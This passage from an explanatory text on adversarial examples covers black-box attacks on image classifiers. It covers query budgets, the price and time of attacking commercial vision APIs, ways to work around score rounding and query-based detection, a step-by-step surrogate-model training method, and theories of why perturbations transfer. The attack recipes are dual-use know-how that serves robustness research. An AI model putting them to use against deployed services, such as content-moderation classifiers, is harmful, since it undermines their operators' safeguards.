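| | HopSkipJump | 9.75 | 2.30 | 0.84 |
| ImageNet, chosen label | Boundary Attack | 87.49 | 82.91 | 40.92 |
| | HopSkipJump | 71.99 | 38.79 | 10.95 |

For ImageNet, a change of length 9.75 alters each colour value by an average of about six of the 255 brightness steps, and a change of length 0.84 by about half a step. Making the model give a chosen wrong label still takes many queries when there are 1,000 classes. After 20,000 queries, the median change for such an attack was still 13 times as long as for one that accepts any wrong label.

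Attacks need more queries when the model's scores are hidden. In the ℓ∞ version of the test on ImageNet, HopSkipJump's median change was 0.057 after 1,000 queries and 0.017 after 5,000, so it needed between 1,000 and 5,000 queries to bring the median within a budget of 0.05. Square Attack, which uses the scores, needed a median of 11 queries to meet that budget on a ResNet-50. The two attacks were tested on different photographs, but that can't explain a gap of about a hundredfold or more.

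A later label-only attack, *ADBA* (2024), saves queries by comparing directions without locating the boundary exactly. It tries two directions at the same distance. If only one changes the label, that direction is better, and the comparison has taken two queries instead of the dozens needed to find the distance to the boundary along each by bisection. If both give the same result, the attack tries another distance.

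### Prices, rate limits and detection

Query counts matter because services charge for queries and limit how fast a customer can send them. Ilyas and colleagues report that in 2018 Clarifai charged at least $2.40 per 1,000 queries, after 2,500 free queries, for a model that detects indecent images. Chen and colleagues' HopSkipJump paper reports that in 2019 Google's vision service allowed 1,800 requests a minute. The table applies these figures to the ImageNet results above, ignoring the free queries. The table is only an illustration, because the attacks ran on the researchers' own copies of the networks and both figures are several years old.

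| Attack on one photograph | Queries | Price | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Square Attack, any wrong label (ResNet-50 average) | 73 | $0.18 | 2 seconds |
| HopSkipJump, any wrong label, median change of 2.30 | 5,000 | $12 | 3 minutes |
| Random directions, chosen label, all scores | 11,550 | $28 | 6 minutes |
| Chosen label, top score only | 49,624 | $119 | 28 minutes |
| Boundary Attack, any wrong label, run to convergence | 1.2 million | $2,880 | 11 hours |
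| Chosen label, 50 noisy copies per score | 2.7 million | $6,480 | 25 hours |

At these rates, the slower methods would cost too much and take too long to alter thousands of photographs, but not to alter one.

A service can also round its scores. If the two-pixel network reported its score to two decimal places, the scores for the second pixel's two queries, 0.302 and 0.298, would both become 0.30, and the estimated rate would be zero. The attacker can use a larger step, such as σ = 0.03, which gives rounded scores of 0.31 and 0.29. The estimated rate is then 0.33 instead of 0.2, but it has the correct sign. Larger steps are more likely to cross a crease in the score, as they did for the first pixel. If the rounding hides everything except the label, the attacker has to use a label-only method.

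Image files impose a similar limit. Ilyas and colleagues' probes changed a typical colour value by 0.001, about a quarter of the smallest step an 8-bit file can record. If a service accepts only 8-bit files, rounding would remove most of each probe's changes, so an attacker would need larger probes there too.

Detection may be a bigger obstacle than price, because all these attacks send hundreds or thousands of nearly identical pictures, which few ordinary customers do. Chen and colleagues point out, without testing the idea, that a service could treat many similar queries in a short time as fraud. This would first block the attacks that need the most queries. An attack that succeeds in a few dozen queries leaves far fewer similar queries to detect, and an attacker who prepares the picture on a surrogate model, a separate model that stands in for the hidden one, may need only one query.

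## Why the same perturbation fools different models

An adversarial example made for one model often fools another model with different parameters, a different design or different training images. Researchers call this transfer. An attacker with only black-box access to a model can use the gradients of a surrogate model to alter images, then send those images to the hidden model. Query-based estimation instead requires separate queries for each image.

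If adversarial examples came from errors peculiar to one training run, they would seldom fool a second network. Those that transfer must come from something the networks share, such as the data, the task or the training method.

### Copying a model from its labels

Papernot, Jha and colleagues (2016), in *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning*, trained surrogates without access to the hidden model's training data or scores:

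1. Collect a few images, such as ten of each digit, and ask the hidden model for their labels.
2. Train a surrogate on these labels.
3. Copy each image and move every pixel of the copy by 0.1, following the signs of the surrogate's gradient for the label that the hidden model gave.
4. Ask the hidden model to label the copies, add them to the set, and return to step 2.

Each round doubles the set, so 100 images become 6,400 after six rounds. When the researchers queried with random noise instead, the surrogate failed to learn.

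Their first target was an MNIST classifier that the company MetaMind had trained for them through its online service. It was 94.97% accurate, while their best surrogate was only 81.2% accurate. MetaMind's model still misclassified 84.24% of the images produced by a one-step attack on that surrogate with ε = 0.3. A surrogate whose training started from 100 digits drawn on a laptop trackpad was only 67% accurate, but MetaMind's model misclassified 78.72% of the images produced by attacking it.

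They then attacked MNIST classifiers trained by Amazon's and Google's services. The table gives the share of 10,000 perturbed digits that each classifier got wrong.

| Queries | Amazon, neural surrogate | Amazon, logistic regression surrogate | Google, neural surrogate | Google, logistic regression surrogate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 800 | 87.44% | 96.19% | 84.50% | 88.94% |
| 2,000 | 95.68% | 95.83% | 91.57% | 97.72% |
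| 6,400 | 96.78% | 96.43% | 97.17% | 92.05% |

The 2,000-query version copies only a random selection of images in later rounds and periodically reverses the direction of the steps. These rates include the roughly 8% of digits that both classifiers misclassify without an attack. But 800 queries were enough to prepare an attack on all 10,000 digits.

The budget of 0.3 is plainly visible, and examples transferred much less often at smaller budgets. Against a network on the researchers' own computer, 22% of examples transferred at ε = 0.25 and 85% at ε = 0.5. Surrogates with a different design from that network also worked, though less well. At ε = 0.4, a surrogate of the same design achieved 76%, and eight other designs achieved between 43% and 66%. *Transferability in Machine Learning* reports that neural networks and logistic regression work as surrogates for every kind of model tested except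 decision trees, which are harder to copy.

Gradient masking does not stop this attack, because the attack never uses the hidden model's gradient. Papernot and colleagues adversarially trained a network with ε = 0.15 and attacked it with ε = 0.3. The attack succeeded 10% of the time using the network's own gradient and 39% using a surrogate's. A higher success rate with the surrogate is one of the warning signs of masking described earlier. Adversarial training with ε = 0.3 cut the surrogate attack's success rate to 1.3%.

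### How much two models share

Tramèr, Papernot and colleagues counted the mutually perpendicular directions in which a single image is vulnerable in *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples* (2017). To first order, a step whose direction has cosine α with the gradient raises the loss α times as much as an equally long step along the gradient. The squared cosines of mutually perpendicular directions add up to at most 1, so at most 1/α² of them can have a cosine of α or more. If a tenth of the full increase is enough to cause an error, up to 100 perpendicular directions can cause one.

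"The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples" tested changes of length 5 to MNIST images, an average of 0.18 per pixel. For a fully connected network, it found an average of 44 perpendicular changes per image that caused an error, and 25 of these also fooled a second, deeper network. Random combinations of these changes, scaled to the same length, fooled the first network 99% of the time and the second 89%. With two convolutional networks, only about two of the 15 perpendicular changes that fooled one also fooled the other.

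The networks' decision boundaries were also close together. In the direction of the attack, the first fully connected network's boundary was 1.64 from the image on average, and the second network's boundary was 0.32 from the first's. A perturbation about 20% longer than needed to cross the first boundary therefore typically crosses the second too, which helps explain why larger perturbation budgets improve transfer.

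An attacker may not need a surrogate model. Tramèr and colleagues took the difference between the average image of a 3 and the average image of a 7, scaled it to length 4, and used it to push each digit towards the other class. Accuracy fell from 98.2% to 39% for a linear model, from 99.3% to 43% for a fully connected network, and from 99.9% to 76% for a convolutional one. The attack uses only the data, so part of what these models share must come from the data.

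### When transfer is weak

Making a second model give a particular wrong label is much harder than making it give any wrong label. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2016), in *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks*, tested five ImageNet networks on 100 photographs. When any wrong label counted, a second network classified only 5% to 39% of the altered photographs correctly. When the attack aimed for a chosen label, the second network gave that label at most 4% of the time.

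Even the untargeted attacks needed large changes to transfer, with a root mean square of about 23 of the 255 brightness steps. Changes below 2 steps fooled the network they were made for but transferred poorly to other networks.

Attacking several surrogates at once favours changes that work on all of them. When Liu and colleagues attacked four of the networks together, using changes of about 30 steps, the fifth gave the attackers' chosen label to 11% to 46% of the photographs. They also sent images to Clarifai's commercial service, which they had not queried to build a surrogate. They judged that the service's labels were close to the chosen one for 18% of the images made with four surrogates and 2% of those made with one.

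Two models can also be easy to fool without being fooled by the same perturbations. Tramèr and colleagues trained a linear and a quadratic model to tell 3s from 7s, and over 60% of adversarial examples transferred between them. They then altered two central pixels in every image, giving them opposite signs in 3s and the same sign in 7s. A quadratic model can identify the digit from the sign of the two pixels' product, but a linear model cannot. Both models remained easy to fool, the linear one by changes to the digit's strokes and the quadratic one by changes to the two pixels, but adversarial examples for one no longer fooled the other.

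### Similar weights, or the same gaps in the data

Goodfellow and colleagues proposed that neural networks all resemble a linear classifier trained on the same data. A linear classifier learns similar weights from different samples of the same kind of data, so a perturbation aligned with one network's weights would also align with another's.

Goodfellow and colleagues attacked a deep maxout network on MNIST and gave the altered images to a softmax classifier, which is linear. When both models were wrong, they chose the same wrong digit 84.6% of the time. For an RBF network, which responds only to inputs near stored points, the figure was 54.3%. Some of this agreement may arise because models tend to choose the same few wrong classes, even if their weights differ. When Papernot and colleagues increased the perturbation size ε, MetaMind's model classified most attacked digits as 4 or 8.

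On ImageNet, Liu and colleagues found that the gradients of different networks were nearly perpendicular. This rules out closely matching weights, but a small shared component in the gradients may be enough for transfer. Their one-step perturbations had a length of about 36 on a 224 × 224 image. If the second network's gradient has a cosine of just 0.05 with the first's, such a perturbation moves the second network's score as far as a step of length 1.8 along its own gradient. Random noise of the same length typically moves the score only as far as a step of 0.09. A step of 1.8 is nearly twice as long as Carlini and Wagner's white-box attack needed on average against an ImageNet network.

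Gaps in the training data can make each network fragile, but they cannot alone explain why the same perturbation transfers between networks. Networks trained on similar images have the same undetermined directions, so all of them can make errors there, but not necessarily the same errors. In the earlier linear example, a second network's leftover starting weights would point in a direction unrelated to the first's, so the step that lowered the first network's score by 5 would typically change the second's by about 0.09.

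Limited data can lead different models to make the same errors when the data determine the harmful direction. In Schmidt and colleagues' two-cluster proof, the attacker computes one pair of shifts from the training set and uses it against every classifier. However, Goodfellow and colleagues note that adversarial examples transfer even between models trained on separate sets of images. Chance features of one training set cannot explain this transfer, so the shared direction must reflect something common to both sets.

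### Fragile patterns that predict the label

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, argue that the common element is a set of real patterns that people do not notice. They define a feature as any function f that turns an image into a number, scaled to have mean 0 and variance 1. With labels y of +1 and −1:

- A feature is useful if the average of y·f(x) is above zero, so that it tends to have the same sign as the label.
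- A useful feature is robust if this average stays above zero when an attacker makes the worst allowed change to each image.
- A useful feature is non-robust if the attacker can push the average below zero.

Suppose an image has one strong pixel that averages +2 in one class and −2 in the other, and 100 weak pixels that average +0.2 and −0.2. Every pixel has independent normal noise with standard deviation 1, and the attacker can change each pixel by at most 0.5 (an ℓ∞ budget of 0.5). The attacker can reduce the strong pixel's average from 2 to 1.5, which leaves it useful, but can flip a weak pixel's average from 0.2 to −0.3.

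| Pixels the classifier uses | Accuracy without attack | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
| The strong pixel | 97.7% | 93.3% |
| The 100 weak pixels | 97.7% | 0.1% |
| All of them, weighted for the best accuracy without attack | 99.8% | 14% |

A classifier trained only for standard accuracy will rely on the weak pixels, because they reduce ordinary errors about tenfold. The calculation also uses the exact value of every average, as if the classifier had been trained on unlimited data, so a shortage of examples does not cause this fragility.

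In their first experiment, Ilyas and colleagues tried to remove the non-robust features from CIFAR-10. For each training image, they altered an unrelated photograph until its activations in the last hidden layer of an adversarially trained network nearly matched those of the training image, then gave it the training image's label. A new network trained on these images in the ordinary way did well on the real test images both with and without an attack, although less well than the adversarially trained network. When the researchers used an ordinary network's activations instead, the new network was accurate on unattacked images but had almost no robustness. Both sets had as many images as the original, so the difference in robustness came from what the images contained. However, the robust set also contained information that adversarial training had already extracted.

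The second experiment kept only the non-robust features. The researchers made a small adversarial change to each training image so that an ordinary network gave it a chosen wrong label, then stored the image under that label. To a person, the image still shows the original class, so the label looks wrong. They trained a new network on these images alone and tested it on normal images with correct labels.

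| Training images | CIFAR-10 test accuracy | Restricted ImageNet test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered towards a random class | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered towards a fixed wrong class for each true class | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Restricted ImageNet groups some of ImageNet's classes into a few broad ones. The last row is the most demanding test. If every cat in the training set is labeled "dog", a network that learned what cats look like to people would call a normal cat a dog and score close to zero. The new network scored 43.7% on CIFAR-10, where guessing gives 10%. The adversarial changes must therefore have contained patterns that also occur in normal images of the class given by the label.

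The random-label result is weaker evidence, because the attack can add a small amount of a robust feature. Suppose a feature is 1 for cats and −1 for dogs, and the attacker can change it by 0.1. With random labels, the feature is at first unrelated to the label, but each attack moves it slightly towards the new label, and a network can learn from that. Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, calculated that this leakage could account for at least 23.5 percentage points of an 88% accuracy. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019), in *Discussion and Author Responses*, point out that the fixed labels prevent the problem. For example, if the researchers swap the labels of cats and dogs, the images labelled "cat" are dogs whose feature has risen only from −1 to −0.9, so a network that relies on it will misclassify normal cats.

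Another critic, Eric Wallace, suggested that the new network was merely copying the first one through its labels, a process called distillation. Engstrom and colleagues replied that copying the first network's features is what they propose, and that the copy would do badly on normal images if those features did not predict real labels.

The theory also predicts that models that learn the same fragile patterns will share adversarial examples. Ilyas and colleagues trained five network designs on images that had been altered to fool a ResNet-50 and given fixed wrong labels. The ResNet-50's adversarial examples more often fooled the designs that had learned more from these images, though only five designs were tested.

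This weakens the claim that adversarial examples come from too little data. Patterns that help classify new images are not accidents of a small sample, and they would still be useful in a larger set of ordinary photographs. Prach and Lampert provide independent support for this view, finding that the weakest directions in CIFAR-10 contain much of the information about the class. The number of examples can still limit robustness once adversarial training stops a network from relying on fragile patterns, because the network must then learn the class from the patterns that remain. That fits the large gains from adding images to adversarial training.

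### Adversarial examples that carry no features

Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, made adversarial examples that don't transfer and from which a new network learns nothing useful. His attack on a CIFAR-10 network lowers that network's loss for a chosen wrong label while also lowering the loss of ten other networks for the correct label, which steers the search away from changes that would fool the other ten. He then repeated the second experiment, labelling each image with the next class in the list. The table is for an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255.

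| | Ordinary PGD | Nakkiran's attack |
|---|---|---|
| Gets the chosen label from the attacked network | 99.6% | 98.6% |
| Gets the chosen label from a newly trained network | 52.1% | 0.8% |
| A network trained on the altered images gives normal images their true label | 23.7% | 2.5% |
| The same network gives normal images the next label in the list | 40.4% | 75.9% |

The new network in the second row was not one of the ten, so the attack found errors specific to the network it targeted. These errors lie within the same budget as the shared ones, and an ordinary attack uses both. In the PGD column, the network trained on altered images also relied more on the visible content than on the adversarial patterns, since it gave the next label more often than the true one. The 52.1% is far above the 4% that Liu and colleagues found for chosen labels, but here both networks had the same design and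 there were only ten classes.

Nakkiran also built a task with no fragile patterns. Every image is either all black (−1) or all white (+1), with random noise of up to 0.1 in each pixel, and 10% of the labels are wrong. A simple classifier can resist any change of up to 0.9 per pixel. Nakkiran trained a ResNet-18 on 10,000 of these images until it fitted 99.9% of their labels. A change of 0.01 per pixel was then enough to change its answer on almost every test image. The network had been robust after a single pass through the data, so fitting the wrong labels caused the fragility. This agrees with Bubeck and Sellke's argument that fitting noisy labels makes a model's score change sharply when the input changes slightly.

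Engstrom and colleagues accept both results. They say they claimed only that some adversarial examples come from useful features, and that correcting overfitting and similar faults will not remove those. They also think Nakkiran's attack supports their account of transfer, because once the perturbations no longer transferred, a new network could no longer learn from them. His images fit the trend they had found across the five designs.

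### Features stored in overlapping directions

Two papers from 2025 look for the cause in how a network stores features internally. Many researchers think that a network represents each feature as a direction in the space of its activations. If it has more features than dimensions, the directions cannot all be perpendicular, a condition known as superposition. When the network reads feature j, whose direction is v_j, it gets

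a_j + Σ aᵢ(v_j·vᵢ),

where the a's are the strengths of the features and the sum runs over all the others. That sum is interference. Suppose 100 other features each have an inner product of 0.1 with feature j. A normal image might contain two of them at strength 1, which adds 0.2 to the reading. An attacker who raises all 100 by just 0.1 adds 1. This is the same accumulation of small changes as in the linear argument, but it happens inside the network.

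Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, trained small models to store 100 features in 20 dimensions. Models with more superposition were generally more vulnerable, except around one arrangement that stores features in opposite pairs, and adversarial training reduced superposition. They could not control superposition in a ResNet-18 trained on ImageNet, so they trained sparse autoencoders, which try to reconstruct activations from a few features at a time. Reconstruction was more accurate for adversarially trained networks, which they interpret as a sign of less superposition. But a network that has discarded fragile patterns has fewer features to store, so the drop in superposition could be a side effect of robustness rather than its cause.

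In *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025) attribute transfer to features overlapping in similar ways in different networks. Rotating all of a network's feature directions together leaves their inner products, and therefore the best attack, unchanged, so networks with different weights can be vulnerable to the same attacks. In experiments on small models, the researchers controlled how often features occurred together in the training data. When features were independent, each network arranged them differently and only 5% of attacks transferred. Linking features in pairs raised this to 33%, and linking them all raised it to 98%. When the hidden layer had one dimension per class, 1,000 attacks found no adversarial examples.

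In larger networks, the effect is clear only when a layer has far fewer dimensions than there are classes. Stevinson and colleagues trained vision transformers on CIFAR-10, with a narrow layer before the final scores. They used the overlaps between class directions to predict how an attack would change the scores of classes it was not aimed at. The correlation between prediction and result was 0.89 when the narrow layer had two dimensions for the ten classes, but 0.16 when it had ten. Attacks still succeeded on the ten-dimensional network, so overlap between classes in the last layer is not the only cause. The researchers claim that superposition is sufficient for adversarial examples, not that it is necessary.

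The explanations are compatible, and each fits some observations better than others:

| Explanation | Observations it fits | Observations it does not explain |
|---|---|---|
| Similar linear weights | Transfer between linear models and MNIST networks, often to the same wrong digit | Nearly perpendicular gradients on ImageNet; errors peculiar to one network |
| The same gaps in the data | Fragility in directions where images barely vary | Why networks err in the same way there; learning from seemingly wrong labels |
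| Fragile patterns that predict the label | Transfer between designs and between separate training sets; learning from seemingly wrong labels | Nakkiran's examples that do not transfer; his black and white images |
| Superposition | Attacks and transfer in small models with too few dimensions | Successful attacks on networks with a dimension for every class; Nakkiran's black and white images |
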